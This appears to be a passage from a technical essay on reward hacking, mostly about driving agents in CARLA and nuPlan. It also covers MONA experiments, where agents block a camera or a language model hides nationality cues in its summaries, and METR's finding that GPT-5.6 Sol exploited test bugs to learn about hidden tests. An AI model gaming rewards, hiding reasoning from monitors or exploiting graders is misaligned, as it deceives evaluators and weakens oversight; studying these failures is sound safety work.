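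This contradicts the traffic result less directly than it may seem to. A language model can read the specification and work out what the tests are for, and stronger models are better at that, whereas the traffic agent received a number for mean speed and had no way to learn that people cared about commutes. The gap in *SpecBench* may also partly reflect lack of skill, because a weak model can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones just because it can't write a more general program. It is hard to tell a car that games its reward from one that drives badly for the same reason.

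### When two rewards can never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the question mathematically. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In the truck example, the proxy and the true value are hackable if all three options are available, because they rank the next lane and the hard shoulder in opposite orders. If the car can only stay or use the next lane, they are unhackable. A pair of rewards that is hackable for one set of policies is also hackable for any larger set, because the larger set still contains the two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

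Their main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the agent can slightly adjust its probability of taking each action in any direction. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore never completely safe to maximise.

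Another version of the truck example shows why the size of the set matters. This time, the two rewards rank three ways of driving in the same order.

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake slowly | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Overtake briskly | 1 | 1 |
| Overtake briskly with probability 0.6, otherwise stay | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only the first three policies, the rewards are unhackable. If the car may also choose at random, it can use the policy in the last row, which scores higher than slow overtaking under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Adding this policy makes the rewards hackable.

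Skalse and colleagues use this kind of mixing for agents that can remember what they chose at the start of a drive. For agents that choose afresh at each step, the proof uses the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum. Each combination of situation and action contributes its reward multiplied by the expected, discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that situation. If policies are points in a space of these visit counts, each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. When two rewards have different directions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other, and in an open set that move can always be made small enough to stay inside the set.

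It does not help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, because either restriction still leaves an open set.

Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has a proxy that isn't constant, ranks the policies differently and still cannot be hacked. One can find such a proxy by changing the true reward gradually until two policies are about to swap places. At the moment of the swap they tie, so the proxy's ranking differs from the true one without reversing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a straight line. When they do, as is always the case with two policies, a reward that isn't constant along the line can only rank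 the policies in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite one.

A car that always takes the same action in the same situation has a finite number of possible policies if its situations and actions are finite, but that number grows quickly. With 10 situations and three actions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. Adding a fourth action increases this to more than a million.

The theorem already applies to a car that can choose between just two actions with any probability, because its set of policies contains an open set. Adding a third or fourth action gives the car more policies on which the rewards can disagree, but it doesn't change whether the theorem applies. The theorem applies because the car can adjust its action probabilities freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of policies, and PPO agents make such adjustments constantly.

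*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that a corrected reward is unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, the best policy under the corrected reward and a reference policy. This means the best policy can't score higher than the reference under the corrected reward while being worse under the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way, so one of those could still score higher than another while being worse.

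*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument from flawed rewards to flawed simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real world would rank them the other way round. Among policies that can change over time, any two versions of the physics that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them makes every policy equally good. A finite list of policies offers less protection here than it does with rewards. It always allows an inexact but unhackable reward, apart from the straight-line case, but the paper gives a counterexample in which the corresponding conditions do not yield an inexact but safe simulator. Limiting a racing car to a few set manoeuvres would therefore not by itself guarantee that a simulator with instantly turning wheels ranks them correctly.

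### What the theorem leaves open

Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition sets no minimum for how much the proxy and the true reward must disagree, so a proxy that gives the higher score to the slightly worse of two almost identical drives is as hackable as one that rewards driving on the hard shoulder. The definition also doesn't distinguish a policy with a high proxy return and a low true return from the reverse, although the reverse is usually harmless because training is unlikely to lead there. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the standard too restrictive to be practical, so their own definition compares the trained policy with an acceptable base policy.

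In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often maximising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return in small artificial environments, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. They generated two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies that ranged from very similar to unrelated. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true return. The true return rose at first and later fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points.

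Under the theorem, almost all of those pairs of rewards should count as hackable, yet fewer than a fifth showed the drop, so the theorem should not be read as a forecast of how often the drop occurs. The 19.3 per cent is not an estimate for driving, because nobody designs a driving reward by blending random numbers, and the worlds had at most a few hundred squares or states. The figure also pools worlds with between two and five actions, so it doesn't show whether more actions make the drop more common. The five cases out of nine in the experiments by Pan and colleagues don't give a usable rate either, since they wrote those rewards to study failures.

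### A CARLA agent that could choose its lane

The CaRL experiments provide some evidence from driving. Roach, the earlier CARLA agent, had to stay in the lane that a route planner chose, because leaving it ended the episode. The planner also chose where the car had to change lanes. If another vehicle was in the way there, Roach had to stop on the highway and wait for it to pass. Jaeger and colleagues observed that Roach often failed to stop and collided.

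The researchers' own reward allowed the agent to leave the planned lane, but at first it hardly ever did. The input image showed the planned route as a coloured strip, and the researchers think the agent learned to steer by the strip and ignore the lane markings. The agent began to choose its own lanes only when they limited the strip to intersections.

| | Earlier input | New input |
|---|---|---|
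| Planned route shown | Everywhere | Only inside intersections |
| View ahead / behind / to each side | 30 / 8 / 19 m | 78 / 50 / 64 m |
| Resolution | 5 pixels per metre | 2 pixels per metre |
| Vehicle collisions | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Route deviations | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Route completion | 94% | 63% |
| Driving score | 41 | 31 |

The agent hit fewer vehicles but took more wrong turns, and its driving score fell by 10 points. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the fall in collisions both to the freedom to choose where to change lanes and to the wider view, which lets the car see fast traffic earlier. They compare only two versions, which also differ in resolution and in how the image represents other road users, so the table doesn't show how much the freedom alone affected collisions or wrong turns. Testing a version with the wide view and the whole route drawn in would have helped separate these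 effects.

CARLA's software normally reports infractions per kilometre. If the collision figures were instead counts per route, most of the improvement would disappear, because the new agent drove about two thirds as far as the earlier one and had about two thirds as many collisions.

None of this was gaming, because a wrong turn earned the agent nothing and forfeited the reward for the rest of the route. The new input made the task harder to learn, and 10 million samples were too few. With 300 million samples, the score recovered to the 64 reported earlier and route completion to 82 per cent, still below the 94 per cent of the agent that had followed the strip. Missed highway exits remained one of the final agent's two main faults. Jaeger and colleagues did not train the earlier version for as long, although they say scores above 50 require the wider view.

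An agent with more possible actions can perform worse for a long time without finding a loophole. A developer who saw only the fall from 41 to 31 might have removed the added actions or blamed the reward.

### Taking actions away

Developers can also prevent unwanted behaviour by making it impossible. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues limited the agent's acceleration to between −3.2 and 2.4 m/s², a range they derived from human drives, and clipped it further to restrict reversing. They do not report what the agent did without the clip, so this is a precaution and not a documented case of gaming by reversing. The reward included a small bonus for every frame without a serious infraction, so a car that could back away from approaching traffic might collect the bonus for longer. It could not have earned the main reward twice by reversing and repeating a stretch, because that reward is limited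 to one completion of the route.

In CARLA, the agent's controls had no reverse, and a single number covered both throttle and brake, so the agent could not press them together. Jaeger and colleagues also restricted how the policy spreads its probability over that number. The original version could put most of the probability on the two extremes, full throttle and full braking, while the restricted version always has a single peak. The driving score, which does not take comfort into account, was 41 with either version.

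This kind of clip is a repair to the simulated world, in the sense used by Dharna and colleagues, because it enforces a constraint that the designer had left implicit. It also spares the designer from having to choose a penalty for reversing. In the truck example, blocking the hard shoulder immediately restores the true value of 480, whereas a penalty would have to exceed 100 points to have any effect.

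Software tools give a language model more possible actions, much as a reverse gear does for a car. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) explains that search engines and web browsers expand a research agent's action space, and that this is risky because the agent's searches influence the information that later determines its reward. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers are increasingly documenting reward hacking in language models that use tools.

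Designers have to know about an option before they can block it, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of actions. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 tools form 190. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of such pairs matters and each takes a fixed amount of effort to check, the proportion that designers can check shrinks towards zero unless their total effort grows with the square of the number of tools. This result is theoretical, with no experiment to support it, and the assumption of fixed effort per pair is doubtful for driving. A single simulated drive can test steering, braking and lane changes together, and many pairs of actions hardly interact.

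Blocking actions can also make driving worse if the designer misjudges which ones a good driver needs. Roach's restriction to a fixed lane, for example, left the car stopping on highways or running into other traffic. Reversing is seldom useful in nuPlan's 15-second scenes, but a car on a real street sometimes has to back up to let an ambulance through or to get out of a blocked road. An agent trained with the clip gets little practice at this, so a developer who later removes the clip would have to retrain the agent and look for new loopholes.

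## What changes when tasks get longer

A task can become longer in three ways. The episode may have more steps, the discount factor may be closer to 1, or the agent may have more chances to take actions that are rewarded only later. These don't always change together. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps at ten per second, but an agent trained on it with a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to rewards more than a minute ahead.

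### More steps in an episode

Suppose a car gets B points for reaching its goal, which ends the episode, or c points per step for circling a roundabout. Without discounting, circling earns more once the episode lasts longer than B/c steps. If arrival is worth 1,000 points and circling earns 0.1 points per step, the threshold is 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at 10 steps per second. The bicycle's 25 laps and the boat's 200 seconds came from the same calculation. A developer who tests this reward on five-minute drives and then trains an agent on half-hour drives makes circling the higher-scoring strategy without changing the reward.

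The car may be able to circle and still reach the goal. If the goal is one minute away, it can circle until one minute remains and then drive there.

| Time limit | Drive straight to the goal | Circle throughout | Circle, then arrive at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 300 | 1,240 |
| 17 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,940 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,740 |

Dawdling therefore benefits an agent even in the five-minute episode, but only if the agent can tell how much time is left. Jaeger and colleagues gave the remaining time only to the network that estimates their CARLA agent's returns during training, because it helps to predict returns and is unnecessary for driving. The driving policy therefore lacks the information it would need to plan a last-minute arrival.

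When a task has more steps, doing less can also lead to a higher score. On CARLA's longest routes, for example, developers raised their scores by stopping the car early.

### A discount factor nearer 1

For the CARLA agent that waited at green lights, driving on was better than waiting only if the probability of a crash at each step was below (1 − γ)/(3γ), a threshold that depends heavily on the discount factor γ.

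| Discount factor γ | Highest crash probability per step | Average driving before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 2.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 0.0034 | 30 seconds |
| 0.999 | 0.00033 | 5 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 0.000033 | 50 minutes |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the acceptable crash rate about tenfold. With either value, driving earns on average 0.25 points per step more than waiting. But a crash also ends the episode, and at the break-even point the lost future reward is about 75 points with γ = 0.99 and 750 with γ = 0.999. An agent with the longer horizon would have to crash far less often before it was worth leaving the light, so it might stay parked for much more of its training.

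The longer horizon would also strengthen Roach's 90-second rule against parking, which had little effect with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.999, a reward 90 seconds away keeps 41 per cent of its weight, so the rule reduces the value of waiting from 750 points to about 445. Driving is then better than waiting for an agent that crashes at most once every 80 seconds, compared with once every five minutes without the rule. In principle, a car could avoid the rule by rolling forward a little every minute or so.

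If the horizon is too short, the agent instead gives too little weight to finishing. The next table uses the earlier example of a car that gets 1,000 points for reaching a goal one minute away or 0.1 points per step for circling, but with no time limit.

| Discount factor γ | Value of driving to the goal | Value of circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 549 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 942 | 1,000 |

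Only the agent in the middle row does better by driving to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the goal is too far away to matter, and with γ = 0.9999, the laps add up to more than the goal is worth. Without a time limit, the agent gains nothing by circling for a while before driving to the goal. Every lap leaves it in the same situation, so if one more lap is worth driving, it does best to keep circling forever.

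Fuchs and colleagues say the racing agent scraped along walls because its horizon was too short. In the earlier invented example of a bend, raising the discount factor from about 0.98 to 0.99 makes braking the better choice, by 165.4 to 163.8.

Raising the discount factor also weakens an agent's incentive to avoid delay. A ten-second stop reduces the value of all later rewards by 63 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99, 10 per cent at 0.999 and 1 per cent at 0.9999. The CaRL reward has no separate term for arriving quickly, so a designer who reused it with a much longer horizon would probably need to add one.

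### A cap that depends on the clock

In CARLA, the CaRL reward pays at most 100 points for covering the route, however long the drive takes. In nuPlan, every simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. A car that arrived after ten seconds could gain no more points for progress, so it had little reason to avoid a crash in the last five. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions, though they give no figures. They therefore added a survival bonus:

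rₜ* = 0.4 × rₜ + 0.6 × 100/150

Here rₜ is the ordinary CaRL reward and 150 is the number of steps in 15 seconds. The bonus of 0.4 points per step adds up to 60 of the 100 points available, and progress accounts for the other 40.

The bonus makes parking much more attractive. The following returns assume that the route takes exactly 15 seconds at a steady speed.

| | Parked | Crash halfway | Complete drive |
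|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 0 | 49 | 100 |
| With the bonus | 60 | 49.6 | 100 |

With the bonus, the reward passes the crash-or-park check from the audit by Knox and colleagues, a check that the CARLA version of CaRL fails. However, the audit doesn't account for discounting. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the crash is worth about 35 points and parking about 31, so the training algorithm still ranks the crash above parking. A complete drive is worth about 52 points, and the agent did learn to drive.

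The total stays at 100 only because the simulation stops after 15 seconds. Suppose the bonus stayed at 0.4 points per step, but the episode ended on arrival and had no time limit. Without discounting, after 25 seconds a parked car would pass the 100 points earned by a complete drive, and after a minute it would have 240. With γ = 0.99, driving would still be better, at 52 points against 40 for parking. With γ = 0.999, parking would be worth 400 points and driving 93.

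This happens because the car stops collecting the bonus when it arrives. If the episode continued after arrival, as it does in nuPlan, a car that had finished would collect the same bonus as one that had never left, and would keep its points for progress. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues dropped their rule against standing still for 90 seconds, since the scenes are too short for it. Anyone who used the bonus on longer drives would have to restore that rule or find another way to make parking unrewarding.

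Agents trained to imitate experts can have the same problem. In one common method, a second network scores how closely each action resembles the expert's, and that score determines the agent's reward. If the reward is never negative, the agent may loop instead of finishing, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls "survival bias".

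For example, suppose the expert takes 100 steps to finish, and the agent earns 1 point whenever it acts as the expert would. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions might earn a point on every second step. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 50 points and the expert's route is worth 63. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth 500 points and the expert's route is worth only 95. If the reward is always negative, the agent can instead limit its losses by ending the episode quickly, even by crashing.

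*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) repairs this by treating the end of an episode as a state that continues to earn reward. The final reward becomes

R = r_final + γ × r_end / (1 − γ)

where r_end is the reward per step after the end, learned from the expert's demonstrations. Applied to the survival bonus with γ = 0.99, a car that arrived would receive another 39.6 points, as much as a parked car would go on to collect. It would then lose nothing by arriving. The paper reports that calculating this sum directly was much less stable in practice than letting the learning algorithm estimate the end state's value like any other.

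### Preparing for a later gain

The driving cases contain little or no evidence that agents prepared for a later gain. The bicycle and boat agents received reward on every lap, and the traffic agent's blockade kept mean speed high for as long as it lasted. The closest case is the CARLA agent that slowed down near green lights, but the evidence that it was trying to catch the next red is weak.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of behaviour in tasks they designed for the purpose. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Read literally, this includes waiting through a green light, because no single second of waiting brings the next red. But agents in their tasks could change how they would be rewarded later, which the waiting car does not do.

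One task uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for at most 50 steps. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then push both boxes into the hole. The second box adds 1 point and 50 steps subtract only 0.5, so the agent scores higher by blocking the camera whenever it has time to do so.

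MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. The agent then has no incentive to block the camera, because the benefit comes later. But it also has no incentive to move towards the hole, so an overseer adds points for actions that seem useful for the rest of the task. In the experiment, the overseer was a program that had computed the best way to push one box into the hole. A human overseer would probably be less accurate, but the researchers also tested the method with random errors added to the points.

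The agent's horizon, meaning the number of future steps it took into account, ranged from one to all 50. With error-free approval, agents that considered one step pushed a single box as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking. In another version, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before agents began to hack.

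This is the most direct evidence here that a longer horizon can cause gaming, because the researchers changed the horizon and kept the task the same. They also started one set of agents from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as agents needed to learn the task from scratch, so it can correct gaming that agents have already learned as well as keep them from discovering it.

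*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA on this grid. In a pilot, it also replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from data. Hacking did not return, and the main problem was that agents did not learn the task well enough. It is therefore still unclear whether approval from a realistic overseer would work as well as the ideal approval.

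### Two steps can be enough

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with only two steps each. In one, it summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. It earned 1 point for matching the recorded decision and lost 1 point otherwise. The researchers had arranged the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Without using nationality, the best possible average was

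0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this, although its summaries almost never mentioned nationality. It described English applicants, who were always rejected in the records, more negatively than Welsh ones. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

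To see how the trick developed, the researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with those of the trained one. With summaries from early in training, the copy did nearly as well, so the tone alone was enough to sway it. With later summaries, the trained model was much better than the copy at interpreting what it had written.

In the other task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program graded by those tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had withheld.

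These results suggest that the number of steps matters less than whether a later reward can reinforce an earlier action. They are weak evidence of how often such behaviour arises by accident, since the tasks were built to reward it. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on competitive bidding. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once. A longer task can evidently make a profitable strategy possible but also harder to learn.

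MONA would have prevented the agent from waiting at green lights. Under the Roach reward, even the slightest movement on green earns more than standing still, so an agent that considered only the next step would drive off. Roach's hand-written rules for desired speed already resemble an overseer's approval. But with MONA, the agent would depend entirely on those rules to brake for hazards, and the rules had errors.

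MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Longer tricks can return too if the overseer bases its approval on how actions turn out, as they did in a version of the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may rule out good strategies that an overseer would not understand, and they do not recommend it for current systems.

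### Long software tasks in 2026

Gaming already makes it hard to measure how long a task software agents can handle. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and the 95 per cent interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one example, the model put exploits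 into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. This is a much clearer case of preparation than any in driving. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. But METR gives no cheating rates by task length, and it believes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

### What carries over from driving

The loop calculation applies to any agent that can keep collecting a reward until its task ends, including one that writes software. The thresholds for waiting at a traffic light are more specific to driving, because they depend on a crash ending the episode. A program that fails a test can often be corrected and run again, so an unskilled software agent has less reason to stop trying.

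CaRL's remedy is also harder to apply to software. A simulator can measure how much of a route a car has covered, but software tasks rarely have such a direct measure of progress, so designers often use tests. None of the driving agents described here could change the program that measured its progress. The model in the MONA experiment, however, wrote its own tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract information about hidden ones. A cap on the total reward would not have prevented either, because each test is rewarded only once and the agent can still pass it without doing the work.
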